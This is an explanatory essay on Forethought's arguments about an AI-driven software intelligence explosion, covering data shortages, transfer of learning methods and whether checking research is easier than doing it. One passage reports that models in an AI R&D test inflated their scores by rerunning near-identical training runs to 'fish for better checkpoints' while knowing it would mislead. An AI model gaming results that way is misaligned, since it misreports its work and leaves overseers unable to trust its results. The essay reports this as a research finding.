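In a software explosion, AIs would take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster on roughly the same amount of hardware. Forethought places the start at the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. It expects AIs at that point to be faster, better read and far more numerous than the researchers, but still worse at learning from few examples. Forethought estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

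A lack of data could delay this starting point. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records show how a good researcher decides what to try next. If reinforcement learning on one kind of task does little to improve performance on others, developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research.

Forethought does not expect the explosion itself to run short of data, because better training methods get the same ability from less data and researchers can try many methods on the same dataset. It does expect two other problems.

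The first is a limit on quality. Filtering brings training data closer to the level of the best human work, and paid experts and practice environments based on real software bring it closer still, but all of these draw on skill that people already have. To exceed that level, an AI has to construct better examples itself. It might spend days on a solution that its successor learns to produce in minutes, much as AlphaZero's network learned to predict the result of a search that used 800 simulations.

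The second problem is that new techniques arrive without explanations, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Models learned about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as from the paper that introduced it. When an AI invents something better, no such material exists, so its successors may understand the new design less well than the old one. An AI that had matched human researchers could temporarily fall behind them again.

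The AI could write the missing tutorials, much as the EntiGraph method expanded a small collection of documents. But EntiGraph used GPT-4 to write the new text, and GPT-4 was much stronger than the model being trained. An AI that has just invented a technique has no stronger model to explain it.

Forethought thinks both problems would slow progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also argues that neither would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes both stages 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second stage is still much shorter than the first.

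During an intelligence explosion, AIs would look for learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. Human brains show that such methods are possible. Forethought suggests that AIs could find better ways to train a model from scratch, let models learn more during a task, derive practice material from a few real examples, or search for entirely new designs.

With such a method, an AI could learn ordinary jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors, but Forethought expects many to accept a deal in which the resulting AI works only for them. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

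Recordings of people at work contain only what people already do. They could help an AI match an experienced nurse, but to discover how a new compound affects the liver, the AI would still need measurements that nobody has made.

### From the data centre to the world

The argument assumes that a learning method developed on digital tasks will also work in laboratories and workplaces. Forethought points out that a trained network often fails on new kinds of task, but the method that trained it may still work on them. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same method trained networks for both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved for hunting and gathering, but people can also use it to study string theory.

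AI companies could also look for such methods on purpose. They could develop methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and keep those that carry over.

These examples show that learning methods can transfer widely, but they are famous because the methods transferred, so they don't show how often promising methods fail to transfer. Evolution also had an advantage over a data centre because it shaped brains in a world full of noise, delay and accidents.

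A search for efficient learning methods on clean digital tasks could favour one that often fails in a laboratory. It would favour the halving method, for example, because no method needs fewer tests in the worst case when every result is correct. But in a laboratory where one result in ten is wrong, the halving method fails 65% of the time. Developers could add noise to the practice tasks, but only the kinds they think of, which might not include a misleading signal like the one in Google's myoglobin screen.

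A method that did well on many different tasks, including some physical ones, would probably transfer. But the physical tests would take time, and the developers might have to go back and rework the method in the data centre more than once. Even a method that transferred perfectly would reduce only the number of observations an AI needs, not the time each one takes.

### Whether every stage bears the same handicap

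Acceleration also depends on how the handicap changes. Suppose that, with unlimited human data, four successive stages of improvement would take four months, two months, one month and half a month.

| Effect of lacking human data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Each stage takes 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
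| The first stage takes 1.5 times as long, and the factor doubles at each later stage | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Progress continues in the last row but no longer accelerates. Forethought expects something like the middle row, because every stage above the ceiling lacks human examples and so loses about the same amount of help.

The handicap may grow with each generation. Song and colleagues found that the same grader had more trouble detecting a stronger model's mistakes, so each generation may need a better judge than the last. Mistakes in one generation's examples could also carry over to the next. But the handicap would shrink if learning became efficient enough for a model to pick up a new technique from a short description. Forethought adds that data may already have become gradually harder to improve as it approached the human ceiling, in which case progress could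 speed up once AI had passed that ceiling. Nobody has observed such a sequence of stages, so there is only argument, not evidence, for choosing between the rows.

Forethought also concedes that limited computing power, and not only a lack of data, could stop the acceleration. Some improvements in training work better with more computing power, which would grow only slowly during a software explosion. If progress depends heavily on such improvements, the explosion might not happen.

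### Whether checking is easier than solving

To improve its own training data, an AI has to recognize better examples than it can easily produce. Forethought argues that setting difficult problems and verifying the answers is easier than solving them. This is true of factoring and of proofs in Lean. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that finding better learning methods is probably checkable too, since developers can train a model with each method and compare the results. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

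*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested almost exactly this step. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, after an adjustment for slower training, and the model seems to have copied older methods.

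The models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be nearly two points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating the winning method several times and averaging the scores would reveal the inflation, so checking a method was indeed easier than inventing one. But the models had a reason not to check properly, so people had to do it.

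Coming up with ideas was only part of the difficulty. Newer models still fell short of the published paper's results, even though their training data probably included it.

A larger experiment was more encouraging about AI agents' ability to check research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents that wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The studies were mostly about small language models, so that every result could be tested by running code. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. In the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

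For many questions about the world, checking an answer is harder than proposing one. A chemist can suggest an anti-ageing drug in an afternoon, but it may take decades to find out whether it works.

### Research that needs what it is meant to produce

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised what may be the sceptics' strongest objection. Judgement about which experiments are promising goes out of date as a field advances, and researchers have to renew it from the latest results, which are always few at the frontier. AIs that need thousands of examples will therefore have poor judgement there. These AIs are supposed to discover how to learn from fewer examples, but that is itself frontier research, so they would need the ability before they could invent it.

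Epoch AI's results fit this objection. If models' judgement came from old examples, we would expect them to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt.

Forethought answers that AIs could make up for poor judgement with numbers, speed and constant checking, while people kept doing the parts of the research for which little data exists. Mathematical results from 2026 give this some support, because models that learn inefficiently still proved theorems that people had failed to prove. But a proof checker could test each of their attempts with little computing power. Testing a new learning method takes at least one training run, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so trying thousands of poor ideas would take far more computing power.

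Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, although the company says people remain central to AI development. The objection makes it less likely that AIs could start an explosion without people, but it does not rule out people and AIs finding an efficient learning method together, with people choosing many of the experiments until then.
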